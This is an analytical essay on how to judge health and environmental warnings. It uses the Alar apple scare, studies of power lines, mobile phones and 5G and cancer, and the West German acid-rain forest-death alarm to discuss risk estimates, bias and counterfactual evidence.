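Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a chemical that the American company Uniroyal sold to apple growers. It kept fruit on the tree longer, improved its colour and helped it last in storage, but it did not kill pests. The Los Angeles Times' *It’s About Apples, and Growers’ Attempt to Make Them Redder* describes an early trial in which only four or five apples lay under the treated trees at harvest, while untreated sections dropped the usual 25% or 30% of their crop.

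The main worry was unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine, or UDMH, from which Uniroyal made daminozide. Some UDMH remained in the product, and more formed when manufacturers heated treated apples to make juice or sauce. The human body probably also converted a little daminozide into UDMH. Studies in the 1970s had found tumours in animals given either chemical. The EPA drafted a ban in 1985, but its scientific advisers thought the studies were too weak to estimate the risk. The agency therefore ordered new studies and reduced the amount of daminozide growers could use.

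The first worrying results from the new tests came after mice had been drinking UDMH for a year. According to the EPA's notice of May 1989 in the Federal Register, 11 of 53 males and eight of 51 females on the highest dose had blood-vessel tumours, compared with none of the 88 untreated mice. The highest-dose mice were taking in at least about 300,000 times as much UDMH for their weight as the average American. Researchers use such doses because an experiment with 50 mice per group would almost certainly miss a risk of one in 10,000.

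The EPA estimated the risk at ordinary doses using a model in which risk falls roughly in proportion to the dose. The tests gave a potency of 0.88 for each milligram per kilogram of body weight per day. The average American took in about 0.000047 milligrams per kilogram per day, so the estimated lifetime risk was 0.88 × 0.000047, or about 41 in a million. UDMH formed inside the body brought the total to 49 in a million. This was an upper bound, and the true risk could have been much lower.

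The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, calculated a much higher risk for young children. Its report *Intolerable Risk* said that children ate more fruit for their size than adults and that regulators did not allow for this.

| Estimate | Exposure covered | Extra cancers per million people |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC, heavy consumers of apple products | Early childhood | About 910 |
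| NRDC, average child | Early childhood | About 240 |
| EPA, May 1989, upper bound | Whole lifetime | About 49 |
| EPA, May 1989, sum of its yearly figures | First six years of life | About 14 |
| EPA's later analysis, as Kuran and Sunstein report it | Children exposed to Alar | About 4 |

California's agriculture department put the risk at less than 0.2 in a million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preschoolers Face ‘Intolerable Risk’ From Pesticides, Group Says* (1989). According to the same article, NRDC was predicting cancers that could appear at any time in life because of what children ate before age six. Kuran and Sunstein mistakenly say the cancers would appear by age six. They also give the EPA's original estimate as one in 111,000, or nine in a million, which may cover less than a lifetime of exposure.

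NRDC's estimate of the risk from six years of childhood exposure was about 17 times the EPA's for the same period, partly because NRDC took the potency of UDMH from older animal research that the EPA's advisers had criticised. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III* calls the two organisations' estimates "remarkably similar", but it compares NRDC's figure for those six years, which it rounds to 250 in a million, with an EPA estimate of 45 in a million for a lifetime.

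Nobody could have settled the dispute by counting cancer cases, because even the EPA's upper bound would mean only about 170 extra cases a year in the United States, among roughly a million new cancers.

### The broadcast and the withdrawal

On 26 February 1989, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* told about 40 million viewers that a substance sprayed on apples was the most potent cause of cancer in the food supply. The presenter appeared in front of a picture of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. NRDC released its report the next day. It had planned for the story to "achieve a life of its own" by being repeated in many outlets. The actress Meryl Streep joined the campaign, which is a clear example of what Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs at work.

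Schools in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and other cities stopped serving apples. Some parents chased school buses to take the fruit out of their children's lunch boxes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alar Panic Shows Power of Media to Trigger Fear* (1994). One caller to a health line asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. These people reacted to a small risk from years of exposure as if the apples were immediately poisonous. The difference between the official estimates may not have mattered much to them. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment in which people would pay no more to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in water when the risk was ten times as large.

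Officials tried to calm the public but damaged their own credibility. The EPA had said that growers used Alar on about 4% of the crop, then raised its estimate to as much as 15%. The Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical* reports that the agency still saw no emergency. The agency wanted Alar off the market because of the risk over a lifetime, but it considered the risk acceptable for the 18 months or more that a ban would take. Worried parents could easily hear this as a contradiction.

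Growers lost more than $100 million by most estimates, and Kuran and Sunstein cite losses of at least $125 million in Washington State alone. Many of these growers had not used Alar, since even by the EPA's higher figure, 85% of the crop was untreated. Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for food crops in June 1989, and in November the EPA announced that it would approve the company's request to cancel those uses (EPA, *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses*, 1989). The agency continued to allow Alar on ornamental plants because it judged the risk to greenhouse workers reasonable (EPA, *R.E.D. Facts Daminozide*, 1993).

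### Was the Alar scare justified?

The growers sued CBS and lost. The judges found that the growers had not produced enough evidence that the broadcast was false, which is different from finding that its claims were true. Negin therefore goes too far in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real*, a 1996 article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, by treating the rulings as repeated vindication of the programme.

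Negin has stronger evidence from the animal tests, which Uniroyal finished after the scare and which supported the claim that UDMH causes cancer in animals. *Daminozide*, Caroldi's paper for a 1991 meeting of United Nations food and health experts, sets out the results. After two years, 81% of male mice on the highest dose of UDMH had blood-vessel tumours in the liver, compared with 9% of untreated males. Many of the mice on the two highest doses died early from other toxic effects, which makes those results hard to interpret. But female mice also had more lung tumours at a quarter of the highest dose, and female rats developed rare liver cancers at doses that did them little other harm.

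The same experts still kept their limit for safe daily intake, which was about 500 times the average American's intake of daminozide in 1989. Critics of the scare often cite this decision, and Kuran and Sunstein write that the panel found that Alar was not dangerous to people. But the limit applied to daminozide containing less than 30 parts per million of UDMH. By the EPA's estimates, Americans consumed UDMH equal to about 5% of their daminozide intake, or 50,000 parts per million. The panel's limit is therefore good evidence that daminozide itself was safe in fresh apples, but much weaker evidence about juice and sauce.

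Elizabeth Whelan, president of the American Council on Science and Health, called the affair a hoax in a letter replying to Negin. Her council had published the booklet of unfounded panics that Reason recommended, and Negin answered that Uniroyal helped fund the council. That funding is a reason to check its claims, but some scientists without that connection also thought the danger very small. Richard Adamson of the National Cancer Institute said eating a properly treated apple was less risky than eating a well-done hamburger.

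NRDC's most lasting point was that regulators needed to take more account of children's diets and sensitivity to pesticides. By the EPA's own figures, bottle-fed babies received nearly nine times the average person's dose of UDMH relative to body weight. The National Academy of Sciences agreed with NRDC's point in 1993, and in 1996 Congress passed a law that gave children stricter protection. NRDC's *All About Alar* presents the law as a result of the work that the report began. The law would be a good outcome even if NRDC's estimate for Alar was far too high, but other researchers were reaching the same conclusion about children, and Congress might have acted without the scare.

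Taking Alar off the market was also easy to defend, because even a small risk is hard to justify for redder apples that keep longer. The EPA expected an orderly ban to cost society between $18 million and $81 million, and thought apple growers as a whole might gain slightly from higher prices. The panic cost growers more than $100 million, even though the chemical was already falling out of use. The big baby-food companies had stopped using treated apples before the programme went on air.

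## Deciding when finding no harm is enough: power lines, mobile phones and 5G

Animal tests had shown that Alar's by-product could cause cancer, so the dispute was about how much harm it did to people. Researchers have looked for harm from power lines and mobile phones for decades and found either weak signs of it or none, and someone has to decide whether they have looked enough.

No study can prove that a hazard is absent, but larger studies can rule out smaller risks. If 1,000 people use a product and none falls ill, the product might still harm three users in every 1,000, because at that rate a group of 1,000 would escape unharmed about one time in 20 (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 100,000 people use it and none falls ill, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of three in 100,000.

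Researchers usually express such limits as a relative risk. A value of 1 means that exposed people fall ill as often as others, and 2 means twice as often. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, allowing for chance. When a study has reported no link, the upper end of this range matters most. An upper end of 1.1 is reassuring, but 5 is not. The interval doesn't account for bias, which can distort the results of a very large study as easily as those of a small one.

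### Power lines and childhood leukaemia

In 1979 the epidemiologist Nancy Wertheimer and the physicist Ed Leeper reported that children in the Denver area who lived near high-current wiring were two to three times as likely as others to die of cancer. They mostly estimated exposure from the type of wires outside a home and how far away the wires were, rather than by measuring the magnetic field inside.

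Later researchers measured or calculated the fields in microteslas (µT). Few children live in strong fields, so *A pooled analysis of magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia* (Ahlbom and colleagues, 2000) combined individual records from nine studies. It found no clear increase in risk below 0.4 µT, where 99.2% of the children lived. At or above that level there were 44 children with leukaemia and 62 without, and the relative risk was 2.00 (1.27 to 3.13). A separate analysis of twelve studies found a similar risk above 0.3 µT, according to *A precautionary public health protection strategy*.

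Chance is unlikely to explain this doubling, but selection bias could. Parents of children with leukaemia rarely refuse to take part in a study, while parents of healthy children often do. Refusal is more common among poorer families, who in some places live closer to heavy wiring. Suppose magnetic fields are harmless and 20 in every 1,000 children live in strong ones, whether or not they have leukaemia. A study invites 1,000 families with a sick child, and all of them take part. It also invites 1,000 families with a healthy child, but only 70% of those in weak fields (686 of 980) and 35% of those in strong fields (seven of 20) agree. The odds of living in a strong field are then 20 to 980 among the sick children and seven to 686 among the healthy ones, so strong fields appear to double the risk.

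Ahlbom and colleagues thought that selection bias might explain part of their result. That bias does not explain the results of the Nordic studies they included well, because those studies took children from population registers and calculated their exposure to magnetic fields, so families had no chance to refuse to take part. The Nordic studies gave a relative risk of 2.13, according to a table in Kheifets, Ahlbom and colleagues' 2011 correction to *Pooled analysis of recent studies of magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia*, but the confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 4.88, so they cannot settle the matter alone.

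Newer evidence has not settled the question. In seven studies published after 2000, Kheifets and colleagues found a weaker association above 0.3 µT, with an odds ratio of 1.44 (0.88 to 2.36). British researchers had found slightly more leukaemia among children born as far as 600 metres from high-voltage lines. But in *Childhood cancer and magnetic fields from high-voltage power lines*, none of the fields calculated at addresses more than 200 metres away reached 0.1 µT, so something other than magnetic fields must explain at least part of that pattern. In 2014 British researchers reported that the association with distance had faded over several decades, although the lines still carried current.

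Hansen and Tickner's label "the jury is still out" therefore suits the claim about leukaemia. But the studies limit how much harm there could be. Only about 0.6% of the healthy children in the 2000 analysis lived in fields of 0.4 µT or more. If such fields double the risk, they would cause about 0.6% of childhood leukaemia. Roughly one child in 2,000 develops the disease, so doubling the risk would give a highly exposed child an extra risk of about one in 2,000.

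### What "possibly carcinogenic" means

The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified power-frequency magnetic fields as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" in 2002, because of the leukaemia studies. In 2011 it put radio waves in the same class.

| Class | Usual grounds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: carcinogenic | Sufficient evidence in people | Tobacco smoke, processed meat |
| 2A: probably carcinogenic | Limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals | DDT |
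| 2B: possibly carcinogenic | Limited evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals alone | Power-frequency magnetic fields, radio waves |
| 3: not classifiable | Too little evidence to decide | Coffee |

"Limited" evidence in people means researchers have seen an association and a causal link is credible, but cannot rule out chance, bias or some other cause. The classes are based on how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer at some dose, not on how much cancer it causes, which is why processed meat is in the same class as tobacco smoke. The word "possibly" is also not an estimate of probability.

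The agency has no class for things that are safe. It had a class called "probably not carcinogenic", which contained a single chemical, but dropped it in 2019. It classed coffee as "possibly carcinogenic" from 1991 until 2016, when better studies led it to change the class to "not classifiable". That is now the best rating mobile phones could get, however many studies found no harm.

### Mobile phones and brain tumours

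X-rays damage DNA by knocking electrons off atoms. A photon from a mobile phone has roughly a millionth of the energy this takes. Phones warm the head, but within the safety limits the warming is no greater than the normal variation in body temperature. The lack of a known mechanism makes harm less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Interphone, a 13-country study published in 2010, compared people who had brain tumours with people who did not. Glioma, the main group of malignant brain tumours, was slightly less common among regular phone users than among other people. Phones are unlikely to prevent cancer. More likely, healthy people who did not use phones were less willing to take part, so selection bias probably hid risk this time instead of creating a false appearance of it. But among the heaviest users, about 5% of participants, glioma was about 40% more common.

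Feychting, Schüz and colleagues think faulty memory may explain this increase (*Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk*, 2024). Interphone's researchers interviewed patients after diagnosis, when a tumour or its treatment might have affected their memory. The people who reported the most phone use claimed over four times as many hours as their mobile operators had recorded. If patients' guesses are also more erratic than healthy people's, patients will be more likely to be placed in the highest-use category by mistake.

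A Danish study avoided this problem by identifying about 420,000 early subscribers from company records and following them through the national cancer register. It found no overall increase in brain tumours. But it counted people with company phones and anyone who subscribed after 1995 as non-users. Such errors make the two groups more alike and can hide a real effect. *Old Wine in New Bottles* (2024), a Microwave News article critical of official reassurance, reports that the cancer agency considered the study uninformative.

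Feychting and colleagues designed another study, COSMOS, to avoid both weaknesses. They asked healthy adults in five countries about their phone use and used operators' records to correct the answers. They followed 264,574 people for a median of seven years, during which 149 developed glioma. The relative risk was 1.00 (0.98 to 1.02) for each additional 100 hours of calls and 0.97 (0.62 to 1.52) after at least 15 years of use. For the tenth of participants who used their phones most, it was 1.07, but that group had only 20 cases and the interval ran from 0.62 to 1.86. COSMOS alone could therefore have missed a large increase in that group.

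Moskowitz and colleagues (2024) called COSMOS "methodologically-flawed" in a letter to the journal. Microwave News' *COSMOS* (2024) criticizes the study for not reporting separately on glioblastoma, the most aggressive glioma. The criticism is fair, but glioblastomas make up more than half of adult gliomas, so a large effect on them should also have raised the total for all gliomas.

### The WHO reviews and their critics

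The World Health Organization commissioned a set of reviews of radio waves and health. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024), the main review of cancer in people, covered 63 articles, all published before the COSMOS results. The combined relative risk of glioma for phone users was 1.01 (0.89 to 1.13). COSMOS recorded about eight gliomas per 100,000 people a year, so even the upper end would mean about one extra case per 100,000 people a year. Karipidis and colleagues had "moderate certainty" that phones do not increase the risk. A second part (2025) covered less-studied cancers.

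Microwave News objects that several of these reviewers belonged to the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection, a private body that sets exposure guidelines, and had long denied that phones cause cancer. Such ties are a reason to check the work, as Uniroyal's funding was in the Alar dispute, but they don't prove it wrong. Microwave News also cites a 2020 analysis in which Korean and American researchers combined largely the same studies and found an increased risk.

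Much of this disagreement is about how far to trust studies by the Swedish oncologist Lennart Hardell, who reported large risks even after little phone use. Hardell's group found about the same risk per hour for cordless phones as for mobile phones, but Karipidis and colleagues point out that cordless phones emit a tenth to a hundredth of the power of early mobiles. Faulty memory of phone use would explain the similar risks better than radiation would. The critics have a stronger point about cancers that take several decades to develop, because few people in any of the studies had used a phone for that long.

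The animal evidence is less reassuring. In an experiment costing more than $30 million, the US National Toxicology Program exposed rats and mice to phone signals for about nine hours a day over two years. At the highest dose, five or six of every 90 male rats developed a rare heart tumour, depending on the signal, compared with none of the 90 unexposed males. In its final report in 2018, the programme called this "clear evidence" of cancer in male rats, but it found none as clear in female rats or in mice. The exposed males lived longer than the unexposed ones. In *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, a review partly funded by the WHO, Mevissen and colleagues (2025) had high certainty that radio waves caused heart tumours and gliomas in male rats, but warned that such results were hard to apply to people.

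In 2026 Japanese and Korean researchers published a partial repeat of the American experiment, in which they exposed male rats to 4 watts per kilogram of body weight, 50 times the international whole-body limit for the public. Neither team found a significant increase in tumours, according to *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer*, from Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA. This weakens the American result but does not refute it. With the same type of signal, the Americans had found the heart tumour in about 3% of males at 3 watts per kilogram and 7% at 6 watts, and a smaller experiment at 4 watts could easily miss an effect of that size.

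### Checking against the number of brain tumours

Researchers can use cancer registries to check for harm without relying on anyone's memory of their phone use. If 90% of adults use phones and phones raise users' risk of a brain tumour by half, the rate among adults should eventually rise by 45% (0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.45). The rise would appear only after the latency period, the delay between exposure and diagnosis.

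No such rise has appeared. American doctors diagnosed about 6.5 malignant brain and nervous-system cancers per 100,000 people a year in the early 1990s. A 45% rise would have taken the rate to about 9.4, but by 2019 it had fallen slightly. Australia has seen no rise in brain cancer either, according to ARPANSA (Pappas, *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*, 2026). Karipidis and colleagues cite three simulations in which a relative risk above 1.5 after ten or more years of phone use did not fit the cancer registry figures.

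The check would miss smaller or rarer effects:

| Possible effect of phones | Expected rise in all brain tumours |
|---|---|
| 50% more risk for all users | 45% |
| 10% more risk for all users | 9% |
| 40% more risk for the heaviest-using 5% of adults | 2% |
| Double the risk of one type that makes up 10% of brain tumours | 9% |

Better scanning or a change in how doctors classify tumours could hide or imitate a rise of a few per cent. In England, for example, the recorded rate of glioblastoma more than doubled between 1995 and 2015 while the rates of some other brain tumours fell. Nobody has established how much of this was a real increase. Microwave News points out that Karipidis's own study of Australian trends left out people over 59, who get the most brain tumours. Even so, a 50% increase should have been visible among younger adults. An effect that takes 30 years or more to appear might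 not be visible yet at any age.

The registries can rule out an epidemic of brain cancer from phones, at least within the first decade or two of use, but they provide almost no evidence about strong magnetic fields from power lines. Doubling the risk for 0.6% of children would raise the leukaemia rate by only 0.6%, which no registry could detect.

### 5G

Fifth-generation (5G) networks mostly use radio waves below 6 gigahertz, close to the frequencies of older phones and Wi-Fi. These waves penetrate up to a few centimetres into the body. Some networks also use frequencies above 24 gigahertz. The body absorbs nearly all the energy of these higher-frequency waves within about a millimetre of the surface, so any harm from them would be more likely in the skin or eyes than in the brain.

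Karipidis and colleagues did not expect to find any studies of cancer among 5G phone users, because the technology was too new. Evidence on older phones applies fairly well to 5G's lower frequencies, but there is less evidence on its higher ones. They had moderate certainty that living near transmitters in general does not increase the risk of childhood leukaemia.

In 2020 a very different claim spread, that 5G masts caused or spread COVID-19. People in Britain and several other countries set fire to masts. Radio waves cannot carry a virus, and COVID-19 spread widely in places without 5G. Cities tended to get 5G early and also had early outbreaks, so maps of the two could look alike. The alarm was false, and people spread it further by repeating it on social media without adding any evidence.

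American health officials reopened the question of wireless safety in 2026. In January the Food and Drug Administration removed webpages that said cellphones were not dangerous, and the health department began a new study, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Studying Cellphone Effects On Health* (2026). In September the department asked the public for research and personal experiences on phones, Wi-Fi, 5G and other sources. The department did not set new limits or find wireless devices unsafe in that request, according to J News Network's *Federal comment period on electromagnetic fields, wireless radiation exposure closes Oct. 21* (2026).

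None of these steps is new evidence of harm. Kenneth Foster, a bioengineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pappas that health agencies would normally review all the evidence systematically instead of collecting people's opinions about what had happened to them. If 90% of adults use phones, about 90% of adults with brain tumours will be phone users even if phones are harmless.

### What would change the verdict

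The case against phones would become much stronger if COSMOS found, after another decade or two, that risk rose steadily with recorded hours of calls. A rise in brain tumours that appeared first in the age groups and countries that took up phones earliest would also be strong evidence, as would a larger animal experiment that reproduced the heart tumours at several doses. If these searches found nothing, the largest risk still consistent with the evidence would be smaller than it is now. Ziegler, Lagorio and colleagues plan to assess the existing reviews together (*Near-field and far-field exposures to radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and cancer risks*, 2026), but this will add no new patients.

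Research on power lines needs more highly exposed children and a way to include them that doesn't depend on their families agreeing to take part, since refusals can bias the sample. One promising design uses blocks of flats with an electrical transformer in the building. Children in the flat directly above the transformer live in much stronger magnetic fields than children on higher floors, but their families are otherwise similar. If researchers identified the children and their diagnoses from registers and still found twice as much leukaemia among the highly exposed, selection bias could not explain the difference.

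## Estimating what would have happened without the response: acid rain

People kept using phones and living near power lines while researchers looked for harm. But governments cut the pollution that causes acid rain, so researchers could no longer observe the effects of the full amount. In the early 1980s, many West Germans expected acid rain to kill their forests. The forests survived, and whether the cuts saved them depends on what would have happened without them.

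### How to estimate a counterfactual

The simplest method is to find a comparable group that faced the same hazard and did nothing about it. If the group suffers the predicted harm, the warning was probably right. If it escapes, that counts against the warning, but the group may have done nothing because it was at little risk. It may also have benefited from other people's precautions, like offices that ignored the Y2K bug but ran software that others had repaired.

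Another method is to compare the change in a place that responded with the change in a control group that did not. Suppose 30% of the trees look sick in two regions, and one region then fits filters to its power stations. Five years later, 20% of the trees look sick in the region with filters and 26% in the other. The estimated effect of the filters is a drop of six percentage points, not ten, because the share of sick trees also fell by four points in the region without them. This assumes that the two regions would otherwise have changed in the same way, and that the wind did not carry the cleaner air across the border.

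Without a control group, an estimate of a law's effect can be too low or too high. American power stations emitted 15.9 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990, when Congress passed a law to reduce acid rain, and 10.2 million in 2004, a fall of 36%. But they generated 25% more electricity from coal in 2004 than in 1990. If emissions had risen in proportion, they would have reached about 19.9 million tons, and actual emissions were 49% below that. On the other hand, some of the fall was not due to the law. As Schmalensee and Stavins explain in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012), the government had stopped setting railway freight rates, which made it much cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest. Emissions were falling before the programme began, and cheaper rail transport accounts for about a third of the reductions in its early years.

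If the whole world adopts a precaution, there is no control group, so researchers have to model what would have happened without the precaution. They check that the model reproduces what has already happened, then remove the precaution and run the model forward. The estimate can be wrong if the model leaves out part of the mechanism, or if people would have behaved differently than the modellers assume.

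Researchers can also test parts that nobody has repaired or protected. An engineer can run an old component under the conditions expected to make it fail, and an ecologist can spray acid on a patch of forest. Such a test shows whether the part fails, but not whether the rest of the system would withstand the failure. A short test can also miss slow damage.

Near misses, in which the harm begins but stops short of disaster, also provide some evidence. If a flood comes within ten centimetres of the top of a levee, the river is dangerous but the levee was high enough, so people can cite the flood as proof of either danger or safety. Reports of near misses may also become more common just because more people are looking for them.

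### A model of the world without the ozone treaty

The best-known use of the model method is Newman, Oman and colleagues' *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009). They simulated a "world avoided" in which governments never controlled ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. This world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Severe ozone loss over the poles lasted all year instead of one season. By 2060, the radiation that burns skin had more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes. In the tropical lower stratosphere, ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years.

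The 3% growth rate is the weakest assumption. It multiplies production about twelvefold over 85 years, but people who could see the ozone layer disappearing would probably have cut production long before then, with or without a treaty. The 2065 figure therefore assumes that nobody ever reacts. The 2020 figure depends less on the growth rate. Laboratory measurements and atmospheric observations also support the chemistry independently of the model. The simulations are good evidence that the Montreal Protocol averted serious harm, but much weaker evidence of how much.

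### Scoring a warning as a conditional forecast

Most warnings describe what will happen if nothing is done, even when the speaker leaves out that condition. If nobody acts and the harm doesn't come, the forecast was wrong. But if people took action that could have prevented the harm, the forecast is untested, and counting it as a failure penalises the forecaster for persuading people to act.

This rule is easy to abuse, because a forecaster whose prediction failed can add the condition afterwards. A judge should therefore check whether the original prediction included the condition and whether the action could have stopped the harm.

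Indirect evidence can still change the probability that an untested warning was right, but the absence of harm after a good response changes it very little. Suppose an observer starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that a hazard is real, then people respond well and no harm occurs. The chance of seeing no harm was 90% if the hazard was real and 100% if it was not. The probability that the hazard was real is now 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.50), or about 47%.

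The observer then learns that a comparator, a place that did nothing, also escaped harm. If the hazard was real, the comparator had only a 20% chance of escaping. Multiplying 0.45 by 0.2 gives 0.09, so the probability that the hazard was real is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.50), or 15%. If the comparator partly benefited from other people's repairs, its chance of escaping might have been 60%, which would make the probability 35%.

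| What the observer knows | Chance of this quiet outcome if the hazard was real | Chance that the hazard was real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 50% |
| Quiet where people responded well | 90% | 47% |
| Also quiet in a comparator that had no protection | 20% | 15% |
| Or: also quiet in a comparator that shared in others' repairs | 60% | 35% |

Damage in the comparator would have changed the observer's estimate much more. If the chance of such damage was 80% with a real hazard and 5% without one, seeing it would have raised the estimated probability that the hazard was real from 47% to about 94%.

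The calculation assumes that the two outcomes are independent if the hazard is real. If one lucky event, such as a mild winter, protected both places, the second quiet outcome adds less evidence. The percentages are also judgements, and people who already know the outcome may adjust them to get the answer they want.

### The forecasts of forest death

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from burning coal and oil, turn into sulphuric and nitric acid in the air. The acids fall in rain, snow and fog, sometimes hundreds of miles from their source. Tall chimneys, an earlier precaution against pollution near power stations, made this worse by sending the gases higher and further. American electricity companies built more than 400 of them, and West German companies built some more than 300 metres tall.

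*Waldsterben*, or forest death, became a national alarm in West Germany in the autumn of 1981, when Der Spiegel published *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981). Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist at Göttingen, told the magazine that the first great forests would die within five years and could "no longer be saved". Other warnings were conditional. Karl Scheffold, a Black Forest forester, said that people would have to rename it the Grey Forest if nothing changed. Peter Schütt, a forest botanist in Munich, predicted an environmental catastrophe if further research supported the theory that sulphur dioxide was the cause.

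In *The air pollution/forest decline connection*, the botanist Otto Kandler compared the predictions with a decade of research. Some scientists had expected spruce and silver fir in the Black Forest to die off within ten years. In 1983 a forestry board predicted that foresters would have to cut an extra 10 million cubic metres of timber the following year, about a fifth of the normal harvest. But annual surveys from 1984 to 1992 found no increase in tree deaths, and foresters did not have to cut substantially more timber.

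Ulrich's forecast therefore failed. What governments did next does not excuse it, because Ulrich had said it was too late to save the first forests. The conditional warnings are harder to judge, because West German power stations began removing sulphur from their chimney gases in 1983.

Kandler argues that these filters cannot explain the survival of the forests, because sulphur dioxide had already fallen steeply when the alarm began. In the Rhine-Ruhr industrial area, the annual average fell from more than 200 micrograms per cubic metre in the 1960s to about 30 in the late 1980s. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because taller chimneys caused part of the fall, and according to Der Spiegel they were increasing pollution in the Black Forest and the Bavarian Forest. Kandler's figures for other pollutants are more useful. Nitrogen dioxide stayed at the same level in rural and forest areas,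 and ozone did not fall in the 1980s, so if the combined stress of many pollutants had been damaging the forests, they should have continued to decline.

Ulrich's explanation also makes it unlikely that filters fitted from 1983 onwards saved the trees that were supposed to be dying. He thought that acid had built up in the soil and released aluminium, which poisoned the roots. Because acid soils take decades to recover, the filters would have come too late for those trees.

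Two experiments tested the proposed causes, polluted air and acid soil. In the first, researchers enclosed living spruce branches in air-conditioned chambers for up to four years and gave some ordinary air and others purified air. Both groups photosynthesised and respired at the same rates, so the pollution was too weak to affect either process. In the second, researchers treated part of an 80-year-old spruce stand with strongly acid water for six years. After eight years its crowns looked slightly better than those in an untreated plot, while crowns in a plot treated with lime, which neutralises acid, looked slightly worse. The first experiment tested only branches and the second only one site, but neither produced the predicted decline.

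The surveys also lacked a baseline, because foresters started counting thin crowns across the country only after the alarm. They counted a tree as slightly damaged if it lacked as little as 11% of its foliage. After droughts in the early 1920s, a Bavarian forester had estimated that 21% to 51% of the forest was endangered or diseased, depending on the part of Bavaria, about the same range as in the 1980s. In the surveys from 1984 to 1992, an average of 64% of Bavaria's state-owned and corporation-owned forest area showed some damage, yet inventories found that the trees there were growing slightly faster than before.

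Faster growth does not prove that pollution was harmless. Kandler suggests that warmer and wetter weather, more carbon dioxide and better forest management probably helped trees grow, and these could have outweighed a loss from pollution. But the forecast was that forests would die, and a small hidden loss of growth would not make that forecast right.

### Where the forests did die

A nearby comparison is the "Black Triangle", where East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia met and power stations burned high-sulphur brown coal with few controls. *Forest growth responds more to air pollution than soil acidification* (Hruška, Oulehle and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 40,000 hectares of Czech forest, mainly Norway spruce, died or had to be felled because of air pollution. Average annual sulphur dioxide levels in the Czech part of the region peaked at 130 micrograms per cubic metre in the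 1970s and are now below 10.

Hruška and colleagues measured tree rings in the Ore Mountains, part of this region, to find out how the pollution had damaged the trees. The rings became narrower in the 1970s and wider again in the 1990s, closely following changes in the amount of sulphur dioxide in the air. Trees on limed soil recovered no better than trees on unlimed soil, which suggests that the gas and acid deposits had injured the needles directly, and that acid soil mattered much less. The study sampled only 15 trees from each site. Most of the spruce stands in the area had been felled in the 1970s and 1980s, so the trees that remained may have been unusually hardy.

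The winter of 1995–96 was something like a near miss. Czech power stations had removed the dust from their smoke before they removed the sulphur, and the alkaline dust had been neutralising some of the acid. During long spells of still air, ice as acidic as vinegar formed on the trees and injured their crowns. Growth soon recovered as sulphur dioxide continued to fall. This is good evidence that acid pollution could still harm these forests and that cutting sulphur prevented more damage.

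The Black Triangle confirms the warning that sulphur pollution can kill a forest, and Kandler agrees. Conifers in the Ruhr had died of the same "smoke damage" around 1900, and spruce returned after the air improved. But the Black Triangle is a poor guide to what would have happened to most West German forests, because its pollution was far heavier. The media often presented photographs of dying trees in the Ore Mountains as typical of *Waldsterben*, which encouraged people to make this mistaken comparison. West Germany's forests would have died in the same way only if their pollution had risen to similar levels, and there is little reason to think it would have.

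Slow damage to soils remains a concern. Novotný, Fadrhonsová and Šrámek (2024), in *Long-Term Monitored Norway Spruce Plots in the Ore Mountains*, describe 30 years of monitoring at 20 plots of young spruce. The typical tree was missing more than 40% of its needles in the late 1990s but 20% or less after 2009, about the Czech average. The soils barely changed. More than 80% of samples were still strongly acidic, and many lacked calcium, magnesium or phosphorus, which Novotný and colleagues think could harm the forests in future. The warning that acid rain damages soil has therefore proved much more accurate than the warning that forests would soon die of it.

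### American lakes and mountain spruce

In 1980, the US Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to study the problem before deciding what to do. The program spent about $500 million over ten years. Its *1990 Integrated Assessment report* drew on 27 scientific reviews of acid rain's causes, its effects and the cost of controlling it.

Both sides could find support in the assessment's results. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) emphasised that only 4% of sampled lakes were acidic and that there was no evidence of harm to crops. It concluded that acid rain wasn't much of a problem. But the assessment also found that acid rain caused most of the acidification in eastern lakes and streams. The Bangor Daily News reported that, according to the final draft, hundreds of lakes and streams needed pollution controls to recover.

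These findings are compatible, because four per cent of a large number of lakes is still many lakes, and the affected ones were concentrated where the soil and rock contain little that can neutralise acid. Acid rain was killing life in some lakes and streams, as claimed, but it did not threaten most American lakes.

The evidence on forests was also uneven. According to the Hubbard Brook Research Foundation, the 1990 assessment found too little evidence that acid rain had caused the decline of any trees except red spruce at high altitude. Mountain spruce are surrounded much of the time by clouds, which are often more acidic than rain. Later research found that acid removes calcium from their needles and makes them more vulnerable to frost. The foundation also reports newer evidence that acid rain stressed trees elsewhere in the Northeast.

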